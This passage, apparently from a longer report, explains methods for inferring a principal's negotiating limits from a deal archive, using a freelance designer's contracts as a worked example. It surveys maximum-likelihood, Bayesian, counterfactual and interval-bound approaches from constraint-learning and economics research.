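No archive comes close to that, but even one unusual offer can help a lot. Suppose a client offers Mara $6,000 on plain terms or $12,000 after 90 days. If she takes the $12,000, she has no limit on late payment. If she turns it down, her refusal is the first real evidence that she might have one. We would learn much less about late payment from ten more offers like her first five.

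### One exception eliminates a limit

The method can just as easily make the opposite error and reject a real limit because of one exception. Suppose Mara had signed fifty contracts, 49 on plain terms and one exclusive. The choice rule would predict about 32 exclusive contracts if she had no limit, so she is clearly avoiding exclusivity. Yet the likelihood of her record under "no exclusivity" is zero, so step 1 of the algorithm discards that candidate. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that it may otherwise select a less restrictive one.

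Sometimes a less restrictive limit is correct. If the one exclusive contract was with a charity, the candidate list could include "no exclusivity for commercial clients", which fits all fifty decisions. But you can invent a less restrictive limit to fit almost any record, so each one should be plausible for reasons other than the exception it explains.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace the ban with a penalty that lowers the reward of any option that violates the constraint. They give each possible constraint its own penalty and look for the penalties that make the record most likely. In the fifty-contract example, the best-fitting penalty on exclusivity is about 4.5. This lowers its reward from 0.69 to about −3.8, so the model predicts one exclusive contract in fifty. If Mara had never signed one, a larger penalty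 would always fit a little better, and the penalty would grow until it was in effect a ban.

Glazier and colleagues tested the method on the same grid that Scobee and Sastry used. To compare the two methods fairly, they converted each penalty into a probability that the option was forbidden, and counted any option at 0.6 or above as a constraint. Their method reproduced the demonstrated behaviour about as well as Scobee and Sastry's, with a similar or lower false positive rate. A cut-off above 0.7 gave fewer false positives but matched the behaviour less well.

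*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead models a limit as a cap on a running total. Liu and colleagues explain that such a soft constraint sometimes allows a high cost, as long as the average stays below the cap. This could describe a designer who occasionally accepts an exclusive client but would not build a business on them. The method assumes the reward is known and can learn only one such constraint.

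Both repairs tolerate exceptions and contracts that were misread, but when a delegate uses them, a high enough offer can still outweigh a penalty. A later section covers this problem.

### Choices with uncertain results

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when each action has one possible result. Accepting a written offer comes close to this, but making a counter-offer does not. If Mara answers a demand for exclusivity by proposing non-exclusive terms, the client may agree, bargain further or leave. A model that assigns probabilities to whole outcomes would treat the client's departure as Mara's choice.

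McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, correct this by modelling each action using only what the person knew at the time. The person weighs expected rewards, and chance then determines the outcome. The researchers also replace absolute bans on outcomes with *chance constraints*, which allow an outcome as long as its probability stays below some tolerance. Their algorithm sets each tolerance as low as the demonstrations permit. For example, Mara might accept a contract clause that lets the client demand exclusivity later if the client is very unlikely to use it.

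The test used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth pick, but its sixth was a mistake, on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The improvement in likelihood had already dropped off after the fourth pick, so a stopping rule might have prevented the mistake, though it might also have excluded the correct fifth pick. Allowing for random moves does not increase the order of computing time. For negotiations, the main difficulty would be estimating how likely the principal thought each response was.

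### More packages than anyone can list

If the table contains only written offers, Z is the sum of a few numbers. The sum becomes unmanageable if the software includes every package the parties might have agreed to. A contract with twenty open terms and five possible values for each has about 95 trillion possible packages.

Robots present the same problem, because their positions and movements vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replace the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether an action is permitted in a given situation. They train a simulated agent to maximise its reward while avoiding actions the network classes as forbidden, then compare its behaviour with the expert's, adjust the network and repeat. They use the agent's behaviour as a sample instead of computing the sum Z exactly. They also penalise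 the network for classing actions as forbidden, to discourage unnecessary restrictions.

They tested this on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, but the hidden constraint stopped them from going back beyond a certain line. Agents trained with the method matched the expert's performance, but so did agents trained with a variant of an existing imitation method. The researchers then applied the constraints learned from the ant to two other robots, a simple point-shaped one and an ant with two disabled legs. Only the new method's constraints let these robots perform at the expert's level. The constraints from two comparison methods led to no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots got less reward than robots trained with no constraints.

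A delegate with constraints like that could look perfectly safe while being nearly useless, so anyone testing inferred limits should count the good deals the delegate turns down as well as the limits it breaks.

The neural approach seems poorly suited to one person's archive. It needs far more data than a few dozen decisions, and it needs a simulator to train in, which for a negotiation means a realistic simulated counterparty. It also produces a network, which the principal couldn't read and correct as they could a sentence such as "no exclusivity".

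### Generating better-paying alternatives

The methods so far depend on a good account of what the person could have done instead. Scobee and Sastry built on the older idea of generating the missing alternatives. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generate routes that are better than the demonstrated ones, treat them as unsafe, and look for a forbidden region consistent with both the safe and the unsafe routes. Their method requires a model of how the system moves.

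*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced a version called Counterfactual KKT that learns this from the demonstrations too. It takes a short stretch of an expert's behaviour, 24 steps in the main experiments, and makes 64 randomly altered copies of the actions. A learned model predicts where each copy would lead. The method scores each copy by adding the predicted reward over the 24 steps to an estimate of the reward after them, and keeps the copies that score higher than the expert's actions. It then trains a neural network to treat these higher-reward alternatives as forbidden.

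The justification is a short proof. If the expert's behaviour earns the most that the constraints allow, any alternative that earns more must break a constraint at some point. The proof requires a perfect expert and exact predictions, and the researchers don't expect either in practice. They checked the rule against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks and found that at least 92% of the selected alternatives contained a violation.

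"KKT" in the name stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard mathematical test of whether a solution is the best available under its constraints. If an expert could earn more by changing course slightly and doesn't, the conditions imply that a constraint is blocking that change. The method uses a simplified form of them to place the boundary close to where the expert stopped.

The method needed both parts. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on the higher-reward alternatives alone, and it rejected every recorded step in all five robot tasks. A network trained on the optimality conditions alone was too permissive in four of the five. The combined method admitted a share of steps much closer to the correct share.

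Counterfactual KKT did much better than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method, even though ICSDICE had additional data that could include violations. In the five robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's, but earned less reward on three of the tasks. A delegate would always be working with a learned or estimated reward, and when the researchers replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations rose in all five tasks, in one case from about 15 to 89 per thousand steps.

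Applied naively to negotiations, the idea would produce absurd limits, because a contract needs the other party's consent, while a robot can carry out an altered sequence of actions without anyone's. Software could easily generate variations on every contract that a principal has signed. Mara's furniture contract paid $6,000, and one small change in her favor would be a fee of $9,000 for the same work. Because she never signed such a contract, the inferred limits would wrongly include a refusal to be paid $9,000, when in fact the client would not have agreed to that fee.

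The software would therefore need a model of the counterparty in place of the robot's model of motion, and the TERMS-Bench results suggest that such a model would be unreliable. The proof also assumes a perfect expert, but people sometimes pass up a better deal even when no limit rules it out. The software should probably use generated alternatives only to suggest questions for the principal.

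## Putting probabilities on limits with Bayesian methods

A maximum-likelihood search returns one set of limits and does not say how likely that set is to be right. Bayesian methods instead give every set of limits a probability. They start from a *prior*, the probability of each set before anyone looks at the records, and combine it with the likelihood to get a *posterior*, the probability afterwards. For a set of limits C and a record D, Bayes' rule is:

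P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) ÷ the sum of the same product over all sets of limits

P(C) is the prior and P(D | C) is the likelihood from the previous section. The probability of a given limit is the sum of the posteriors of all the sets that contain it.

### Mara's posterior

Suppose that, before seeing Mara's records, we think there is a 5% chance that she refuses exclusivity and, independently, a 5% chance that she refuses 90-day terms. Her five plain deals change the probabilities as follows:

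| Limits | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.25% | 0.0035 | 0.0032 | 8.9% |
| No 90-day terms only | 4.75% | 0.0041 | 0.0002 | 0.6% |
| No exclusivity only | 4.75% | 0.62 | 0.0295 | 83.5% |
| Both | 0.25% | 1 | 0.0025 | 7.1% |

Adding the probabilities of the rows that contain each limit gives about 91% for "no exclusivity" and 8% for "no 90-day terms". The set with both limits had the highest likelihood, but its posterior probability is only 7% because its prior probability was low.

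Like Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold, the prior determines how much evidence is needed to accept a limit. With a prior of 5%, the odds against a limit are 19 to 1, so the records must be more than 19 times as likely with the limit as without it before the limit becomes more probable than not. The limit on exclusivity easily meets this requirement, since it makes the records 178 times as likely. Adding the limit on 90-day terms makes them only 1.6 times as likely again, which is too little. The prior also works better than the threshold when there are few records. After a single plain deal, the probability that Mara refuses exclusivity would be 13%, whereas the threshold of 0.1 would already have accepted the limit.

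These percentages depend on the assumed rewards. If the reward for exclusivity is −0.69 instead of 0.69, the posterior for "no exclusivity" falls from 91% to 26%. When both rewards seem equally plausible beforehand, the software can treat the reward as another unknown and average over it. The posterior is then 40%, well below the midpoint of the two figures, because five plain deals are also evidence that Mara doesn't much like exclusivity.

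### Sampling sets of limits

Mara's table needs only four rows. A robot's map with 100 squares, any of which might be forbidden, has more than 10^30 possible sets of constraints, far too many to list. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore explore the possibilities with a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their method, Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning or BICRL, looks for a set of constraints together with a penalty for breaking them. The search works roughly like this:

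1. Start with an arbitrary set of constraints and an arbitrary penalty.
2. Propose one small change, either switching a single constraint on or off or adjusting the penalty.
3. Compute the prior times the likelihood for the proposal.
4. If this score is at least as high as the current one, accept the change. If it is lower, accept the change with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
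5. Repeat many times, keeping a record of every set visited.

Because the search sometimes accepts a worse set, it doesn't get stuck at the first good one it finds. In the long run, the share of steps it spends at each set matches that set's posterior probability. If the search is at "no exclusivity only" for Mara and proposes dropping that limit, the score falls from 0.0295 to 0.0032, so the search accepts the change about 11% of the time.

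Liu and colleagues describe two ways to summarise the result. The first is to report the most probable combination, which for Mara is a limit on exclusivity and nothing else. The second is to average over all combinations, which gives the 91% and the 8%. The average is more useful to a delegate because the most probable combination doesn't show how close the alternatives were in probability.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which led to safer behaviour. It can also learn from demonstrators who sometimes choose badly. Because it can learn from partial demonstrations and even isolated choices, it would suit an archive with missing emails. Liu and colleagues note that the tests mainly involved environments with a finite number of situations, and that extending the method to continuous environments is an open problem. This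 matters less for contracts, where the list of candidate limits is usually short enough to score every combination without sampling.

A posterior can also serve as the prior for the next batch of records, but only if those records are new. If the software scored Mara's five deals a second time, the probability that she refuses exclusivity would rise from 91% to 99.9% without any new evidence. A delegate that updates its estimates every night could easily make this mistake.

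Researchers have found several uses for the uncertainty itself. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws several possible constraints from the posterior and uses them to choose which demonstrations to request next. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, then looks for a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Liu and colleagues add that this method can also indicate when the user has enough demonstrations.

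### Ranked groups and graded penalties

In robot tasks, the slow part of BICRL is step 3, because the software has to work out again how the robot would behave under each proposed set of constraints. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid this by learning from comparisons between demonstrations. They start from a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers demonstration A to demonstration B:

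P(A preferred to B) = e^(β × reward of A) ÷ (e^(β × reward of A) + e^(β × reward of B))

This is the choice rule for packages with only two options, with β as the consistency parameter. The reward includes any penalties for breaking constraints. To test a proposed constraint, the software only has to recalculate the rewards of demonstrations it already has.

A person can sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of comparing every pair by hand. The software then treats each demonstration as preferred to every demonstration in a worse group. In one experiment, three groups of 60 demonstrations each yielded 10,800 comparisons.

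Each possible constraint has its own switch and its own penalty, so the method can distinguish minor violations from serious ones. A ranking shows which group is worse but not by how much, so Papadimitriou and Brown also ask the person to compare the gaps between groups. The person might say that the gap between bad and very bad is about four times the gap between good and bad. The software then subtracts a margin from the better demonstration's score in each comparison, which forces it to find larger penalties to explain the same ranking. It tries different margins until the gaps between the groups' average rewards roughly match those the person described.

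In a simulated test of this method, a moving point had to reach a goal without entering two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. Even without margins, the method correctly identified which two of the four features were constraints. An older method without the switches also assigned penalties to features that should have had none. Adding the margins brought the estimated penalties much closer to the true ones.

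The experiments also used simulated half-cheetah and ant robots, each with a boundary at an unknown position. The comparison method was the running-total cap from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*.

| Robot and true boundary | Mean squared error, new method | Mean squared error, comparison method | Running time, new method | Running time, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
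| Half-cheetah, at 8 | 0.073 | 69.74 | 55 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Ant, at 10 | 0.20 | 103.37 | 53 minutes | 6.3 hours |

An error of 69.74 corresponds to a typical distance of about 8.4, so the comparison method missed the half-cheetah's boundary almost completely. It tended to place the boundary near the robots' starting point. But the new method was given labelled examples of bad behaviour, which make a boundary much easier to find. It had 100 demonstrations labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the comparison method had 200 good demonstrations, some of which crossed the boundary.

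A principal could supply similar labels. Mara might sort twelve real or invented contracts into those she would happily sign, those she would regret and those she would never sign. With four in each group, that gives 48 comparisons in a few minutes. The formula treats these comparisons as independent, but they all come from twelve decisions, so the posterior would probably be too confident. The method would also still treat "never" as a large penalty instead of a ban.

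### Every constraint that fits the record

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, use a much stricter likelihood. They assume that a demonstrator's route is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. They find every constraint of a given form, such as a box-shaped obstacle, under which the route is locally optimal. They give these constraints equal likelihood and all others zero. To compute the posterior, they remove the constraints with zero likelihood and rescale the prior probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

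For Mara, the equivalent assumption is that she always picks the best package her limits allow. If exclusivity had a reward of 0.69, a single plain deal would then raise the probability that she refuses exclusivity from 5% to 100%. At −0.69, all five deals would leave it at 5%, since plain terms would be the best package anyway. Nobody knows the rewards of contract terms well enough to rely on such a rule. The softer choice rule gives 91% and 26% for the same two rewards, which still differ widely but leave room for doubt in both cases.

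How Chou and colleagues use their posterior is more relevant to a delegate. In one simulation, a drone carrying a load of unknown weight had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size after seeing a single demonstration. A planner that weighed all the possible constraints averaged 0.54 violations per flight. A second planner sampled possible constraints and tried to obey them all, adding more until no route was left, and averaged 1.30. A third avoided only what was certainly forbidden and averaged 9.10.

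Excessive caution also increased the control effort needed. In a maze, the planner that used the posterior reached the goal with an average control effort of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that obeyed every constraint that might exist.

In a third simulation, a robot arm hit a box that was not in its model. No single obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the software added a second obstacle and updated its probabilities. Similarly, a record in a principal's archive that none of the candidate limits explains would suggest that the list is incomplete. The softer choice rule doesn't give a clear signal like this, because "no limits" always keeps some probability. The software would have to check separately whether even the most probable set of limits predicts the principal's choices badly.

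### Allowing for lapses

If a model assumes that the principal never breaks a limit, a single deal that violates a proposed limit gives that limit a likelihood of zero, and so a posterior of zero whatever the prior. BICRL avoids this by using a finite penalty. A simpler option for an archive of deals is to assume that a deal will occasionally break a real limit, or appear to. Mara might overlook a clause or give in on a bad day, or the software might misread a contract.

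Suppose that a limit lapses 5% of the time, and that during a lapse Mara chooses as if she had no limit. To keep the arithmetic short, compare only "no exclusivity" with "no limit", again starting from 5%. If she has the limit, the chance that she picks plain terms in one deal is:

0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 32% = 88%

Without the limit, the probability of a plain deal is 32%. Five plain deals are about 151 times as likely if she has the limit, so the posterior probability that she has it is 89%.

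Suppose that a sixth client offers the same three packages and Mara accepts exclusivity. If she has no limit, the chance of this was 65%. If she has the limit, she would accept only during a lapse, so the chance was 5% of 65%, or about 3%. The sixth deal therefore divides the odds that she has the limit by 20, and the posterior falls from 89% to 28%. Under the strict likelihood, it would have fallen to zero.

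One exclusive deal always multiplies the odds of a limit by the lapse rate, whatever the reward for exclusivity. About three more plain deals would bring Mara's posterior back to 89%. In the earlier example of 49 plain contracts and one exclusive one, a limit would remain almost certain, but only relative to having no limit at all, since a large penalty would fit the same record.

The lapse rate needs to be chosen carefully, because after Mara's six deals a rate of 1% gives a posterior of 8%, while a rate of 10% gives 40%. A person can measure part of the rate by checking a sample of rows and counting how many the software misread. Once someone has confirmed that Mara did sign the exclusive contract, misreading is ruled out, so the rate for that row should cover only the chance that she broke her own rule.

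### Where the prior comes from

Researchers often avoid choosing a prior by making every possibility equally likely. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this when inferring rewards, but notes that other priors could include knowledge about the field or about the particular demonstrator. According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL also starts from an uninformative prior. For a list of limits, making all sets equally likely is far from neutral, because it gives each limit a 50% chance. The table shows how Mara's posteriors change with the prior, assuming no lapses:

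| Prior for each limit | Posterior for "no exclusivity" | Posterior for "no 90-day terms" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 91% | 8% |
| 20% | 98% | 29% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 62% |

With a prior of 50%, the software would rate Mara as more likely than not to refuse 90-day terms, although none of her deals tested that limit. The records contain so little evidence about late payment that the prior almost entirely determines the answer. A bad prior therefore causes the largest errors where the records are least informative. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses priors to represent uncertainty about situations that the demonstrations never covered.

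Whoever sets the prior can check it by working out how many limits it implies across the whole candidate list and asking whether that sounds like a typical client. With 20 independent candidates at 5% each, the principal would have one limit on average and a 64% chance of at least one. At 20% each, the average would be four. The candidates may not be independent, however, since a designer who refuses exclusivity may also be more likely to refuse to give up copyright.

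There seems to be no published test of priors for negotiating limits, but there are several possible sources. One is the norms of the principal's trade. If a fifth of freelance designers say that they never accept exclusivity, 20% is a reasonable starting probability that Mara never would either. But some of the designers who say this would sign for a large enough premium. Standard contracts can also make limits look firmer than they are, because they often contain opening positions that their authors expect to give up. A norm among large studios may also be a poor guide to a freelancer who needs the work.

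Records from similar principals might be more specific. Liu and colleagues describe a method that sorts demonstrations by the type of expert who probably produced each one, then infers separate constraints for each type. Software could group designers similarly and use the limits common in Mara's group as her prior. Small groups give very rough figures, though. If two of ten similar designers refuse exclusivity, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. The group may also share a circumstance instead of a limit, such as a large client that forbids its designers from working exclusively for anyone else.

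Training a model on many cases could reduce the number of records it needs from each person. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) uses a trained model to infer a robot partner's constraints from earlier joint work. In a test with two mobile robot arms, the share of constraints it got wrong fell from 19% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. To train such a model for negotiators, researchers would need many archives from people whose true limits they already knew.

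A language model can quickly supply a prior for any limit, and its answer may be better than giving every limit the same number. But it has learned from what people write about contracts, and they may write more about terms they hate than about terms they accept. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question. If many delegates use the same model, they will all make the same mistakes. One way to test the model is to ask it about principals who have already stated their limits, and check whether about 20% of the limits it rates at 20% turn out to be real.

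The model must not see the records that the software will score later. If it reads Mara's five deals and answers 90%, and the software then uses that as the prior when it scores the same deals, the posterior will be about 99.9%. Much of that confidence comes from counting the deals twice.

The principal's private statements are the most personal source. To use one, the software needs an estimate of how much more often people with the limit say such things than people without it. Suppose that 30% of designers who refuse exclusivity would at some point write "I don't do exclusives" to a bookkeeper, and that 2% of the others would write it too, perhaps after a bad experience with one client. The message then multiplies the odds of the limit by 15, which raises a prior of 5% to 44%. Her five deals would then raise it to about 99%.

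Both percentages in that example are guesses, and a private statement can mislead even when it is sincere. Mara may have written hers three years ago, when she had more work than she could handle. She may have meant only exclusive contracts with agencies, which would make her limit narrower than the sentence suggests. If she wrote the message to explain one of the five refusals, it is not independent of that refusal, so multiplying the two factors would overstate the evidence.

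## Limits that were never tested

If Mara has never signed away her copyright, she may be unwilling to, or no client may have asked. Her archive looks the same in both cases. An archive contains evidence of a limit only if a decision tested it, meaning that the principal could have crossed the limit and would have gained by doing so.

### Counting tests instead of deals

Each of Mara's five deals tested a limit on exclusivity. Each time she chose plain terms, the odds that she refuses exclusivity rose by a factor of 3.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.8, which is the ratio of the total weights without and with the limit. From a prior of 5%, the probability rises as follows:

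| Tests in which Mara chose plain terms | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "no exclusivity" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 13% |
| 3 | 22 | 54% |
| 5 | 178 | 90% |

The last figure is slightly below the earlier 91% because this comparison leaves out a possible limit on 90-day terms.

The first row would still apply if Mara had closed two hundred deals and no client had ever offered exclusivity. A deal that gave her no chance to cross the limit multiplies the limit's odds by 1, so any number of such deals leaves the probability at 5%.

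Refusals of bad offers are only a little more useful. Suppose clients ask for exclusivity without paying a premium, so the package has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for plain terms. Each refusal then multiplies the odds by 1.1, and about 11 refusals match one of Mara's original tests. If the weight is 0.01, it takes about 104. Nobody can estimate the reward of an unattractive contract well enough to know which weight is right, so a long run of such refusals should count for very little.

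A very tempting offer can provide more evidence than several ordinary tests. If a client offered a premium large enough to give exclusivity 20 times the weight of plain terms, a single refusal would multiply the odds that the person has a limit against exclusivity by about 19, raising the probability from 5% to 50%.

The software should store the number of times each limit has been tested next to its probability. Mara's limit on copyright might have a probability of 5% because that was the prior and no client has ever tested it. Another limit might have started at 50% and fallen to 5% after she signed a contract that crossed it. A delegate has some reason to offer a term that crosses the second limit, but only a guess about designers in general to support crossing the first.

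It isn't always clear whether an offer tested a limit. The furniture company offered Mara an extra $1,500 for exclusivity, but if she expected to lose $2,000 of other work, refusing was simply the better choice. Chou and colleagues faced a similar problem in their 2018 paper because people using a driving simulator didn't always drive the best route. They treated an alternative route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human route's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. Software for contracts could use a similar margin and count an offer as a full test only if it beat the chosen package under every plausible set of rewards.

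### What safe behaviour can prove

The same paper includes a theorem about how much anyone can learn from a demonstrator who never breaks a constraint. If a robot that always takes the best permitted route passes up a shorter one through ten positions, at least one of those positions must be forbidden, but it could be any of them. The software can identify it with certainty only if other demonstrations show that the remaining nine are safe. The forbidden position is then one step from a safe one, so it lies close to the edge of the forbidden region.

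The software can therefore learn with certainty only an outer shell of the region, which is as thick as the longest step the robot can take. If the robot moves continuously, the shell shrinks to the boundary.

Demonstrations may not reveal all of an obstacle's outer shell, depending on what the demonstrator wants. If the goal is the shortest path, a straight stretch of the journey provides no evidence of a constraint, because there was no shorter route to pass up. In one simulation, the software could not conclusively identify parts of an obstacle near its long straight edges, because every shorter path through those parts crossed more than one unknown position.

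The number of changed terms is a rough measure of how far an offer is from a person's past deals. If Mara turns down a package that pays better than her usual contract and otherwise differs only in exclusivity, then exclusivity is the likely reason. If she turns down a contract with five unfamiliar terms, at least one of them may be unacceptable to her, but we can't tell which.

Ten candidate limits, each of which Mara may or may not hold, make 1,024 combinations. If we assume that she always picks the best package her limits allow, refusing a better package that crosses one candidate limit eliminates 512 combinations, while refusing one that crosses five eliminates only the 32 in which she holds none of those five.

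This gap in knowledge is more dangerous for a delegate than for a robot. A robot can't reach the middle of a forbidden region without crossing its edge, so it only needs to avoid the edge. But a client can propose a contract with five unfamiliar terms in the first email, and the delegate has to respond even though the principal has never dealt with anything similar.

The software can be certain about more untested terms when it knows what shape a limit has. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), by the same researchers, classes a position as forbidden if every constraint of the assumed shape that fits the evidence forbids it. If we know that an obstacle is a box, for example, finding its outer faces tells us that the inside is forbidden too. Many contract limits have a similarly simple shape. If Mara has a limit that rules out payment after 90 days,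 it presumably rules out 120 days too, even if no client has ever suggested that. But the software can't infer a limit on copyright from one on exclusivity in this way.

### From 256 possibilities to 3

Chou and colleagues illustrate the value of untaken routes with a grid of 25 squares. A traveller crosses it by the shortest permitted route, moving in any of eight directions and staying out of a hidden U-shaped region. Before any demonstration, each square may be forbidden or not, which makes 2^25, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The researchers counted how many remained after each demonstration:

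| Demonstrations | Sets left, using only the routes taken | Sets left, also using shorter routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The routes taken can only show which squares are safe. After four demonstrations, the traveller had visited 17 squares. Any of the other eight could still be forbidden, which gives 2^8, or 256, possible sets of forbidden squares. But every shorter route the traveller passed up must contain a forbidden square, which leaves only three sets. Six of the eight squares are forbidden in all three. At least one of the other two is also forbidden, but no further journey of this kind could show which, because every shorter route through one also passes through the other.

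An archive of signed contracts can show that certain terms are acceptable to the principal, but it can never show that any term is forbidden. Better offers that the principal turned down narrow the range of possible limits much more.

Suppose every client who asks Mara for exclusivity also asks for her copyright, and she always turns down the combination despite a large premium. She may be unwilling to grant exclusivity, to transfer copyright, or to do either. More offers of the same combination wouldn't narrow these three possibilities, but her response to an offer with exclusivity alone could rule out at least one.

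The grid is a favourable case because the researchers knew the traveller's goal exactly and could list every shorter route. Mara's rewards are estimates, and her list of options contains only what clients put in writing. A real archive would leave more possible sets of limits, and the true set might not be among them.

Some methods try to infer limits in the untested region. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat everything the expert did as allowed and everything else as unlabelled. They generate routes that score higher than the expert's, find the points on them that are furthest from anything the expert did, and class those points as forbidden. The user sets the minimum distance. If it is zero, the method forbids nearly everything the expert never visited. Peng and Billard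 say that choosing the distance can be tricky, but they consider some such setting unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations.

In a contract archive, the terms furthest from past deals are often the ones that nobody has proposed. Measuring distance from past behaviour makes sense for a robot that could have gone anywhere, but with contracts it would tend to reject an offer for being both unusual and well paid. It seems safer to label each term as accepted before, refused in a test, or untested.

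### Intervals for prices and other numbers

A numerical limit, such as a lowest fee, usually can't be determined exactly from a few deals. Chou and colleagues recovered one exactly in a simulation where a robot crossed hilly ground without using any slope of 0.05 or steeper. The software found that threshold from a single route, choosing among values 0.005 apart. But hilly ground offers many slopes just below and just above the threshold, while a principal may see only four or five prices, all far from the limit.

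Economists have a cautious way to handle this. In Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, the subject is auctions in which people call out rising bids until only one bidder remains. Bidders often raise the price in jumps or stay silent, so their last bid may be well below what they would have paid. The two economists make only two assumptions:

1. Bidders do not bid more than they are willing to pay.
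2. Bidders do not let someone else win at a price they are willing to beat.

Each bid is then a lower bound on what that bidder would pay. The winning bid, plus the smallest raise allowed, is an upper bound on what each loser would have paid.

Haile and Tamer applied this to US Forest Service auctions of timber contracts in Washington and Oregon, and got tight bounds on the distribution of bidders' valuations. The top two bids were usually close, with a median gap of $309 against a median winning bid of $55,623. In simulations, they also tested an older method that treats each losing bid as the bidder's true valuation. Its 90% confidence bands missed the true distribution over most of the range. A delegate would make a similar mistake if it took the lowest fee Mara has accepted as the lowest she would accept.

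Auctions also leave some valuations untested. If the seller sets a minimum price, people who value the item at less than that don't bid, so the bids can't be used to infer how valuations are distributed below it.

Back-and-forth haggling is closer to a delegate's work. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products. They assume that sellers never accept or propose a price below their own valuation, and never walk away from a price above it. For each seller, this gives:

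highest price the seller walked away from ≤ seller's valuation ≤ lowest price the seller accepted or proposed

A seller's valuation is the lowest price they would take. It always has an upper bound, because every eBay seller in the data posted a price. The data give a lower bound above zero only if the seller ended the talks. If the talks ended in a sale or the buyer gave up, a valuation of zero is still consistent with the data, so the bounds are often wide.

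Freyberger and Larsen tried to narrow their bounds with further assumptions. One was that a seller who opens at a higher price values the item at least as much as one who opens lower. For all 36 products, the lower bound then exceeded the upper bound at some prices, which shouldn't happen if the assumption is true. Hidden differences between items, such as a cracked screen, are a possible cause. Opening prices are therefore a risky guide to a seller's minimum.

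The economists also checked their weaker assumptions against private information. Sellers on eBay can secretly instruct the site to accept any offer above one price and decline any offer below another. In 363 negotiations over the best-selling mobile phone, the seller had set both prices, and these prices were consistent with all the bounds that did not rely on the assumption about opening prices.

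The same inequality works for one person's fee. Suppose that Mara's archive contains these decisions about a standard job, in this order:

| Mara's decision | Range for her lowest fee afterwards |
|---|---|
| Accepts $6,000 | $0 to $6,000 |
| Proposes $5,400, and the client declines | $0 to $5,400 |
| Walks away from $4,500 | $4,500 to $5,400 |
| Answers an offer of $5,000 by asking for $5,700, and gets it | $4,500 to $5,400 |
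| Accepts $6,000 twenty more times | $4,500 to $5,400 |

Mara may have asked for more than $5,000 only because she thought she could get it, so that offer doesn't narrow the range of her possible minimums. The last twenty deals don't narrow it either, since we already knew she would accept $6,000.

A lowest fee of $4,600, $5,000 or $5,300 would fit these records. The delegate may turn down work that Mara wants if it uses $5,400 as the minimum, or accept a fee she would refuse if it uses $4,500. Every figure within the range satisfies the inequality, so any preference among them has to come from the prior.

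If Mara later accepted $4,200 for the same kind of job, no single limit would fit all her decisions. The software should report a conflict instead of averaging the amounts. She may have had less work that month, or the software may have misread an offer.

Combining decisions from different months also assumes that her lowest fee stayed the same. Freyberger and Larsen avoided this assumption, even for a seller who might deal with two buyers only a week apart, by using only one buyer per seller. The assumption is safe for a true limit but not for a reservation price. The inequality alone isn't enough to tell which of the two it bounds.

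Negotiations can also fail when there is a price both sides would accept. For the median product on eBay, at least 37% of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did ended without a sale. If two of Mara's negotiations over price broke down, there may still have been a fee that she and each client would have accepted. The fee on offer when she walked away is evidence about her minimum, but the breakdown itself is not.

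### Why delegates meet more untested limits

Untested limits matter mainly because a delegate will probably receive more offers than its principal, and stranger ones. In Anthropic's week-long office marketplace, the average employee's agent took part in more than five deals, counting both purchases and sales.

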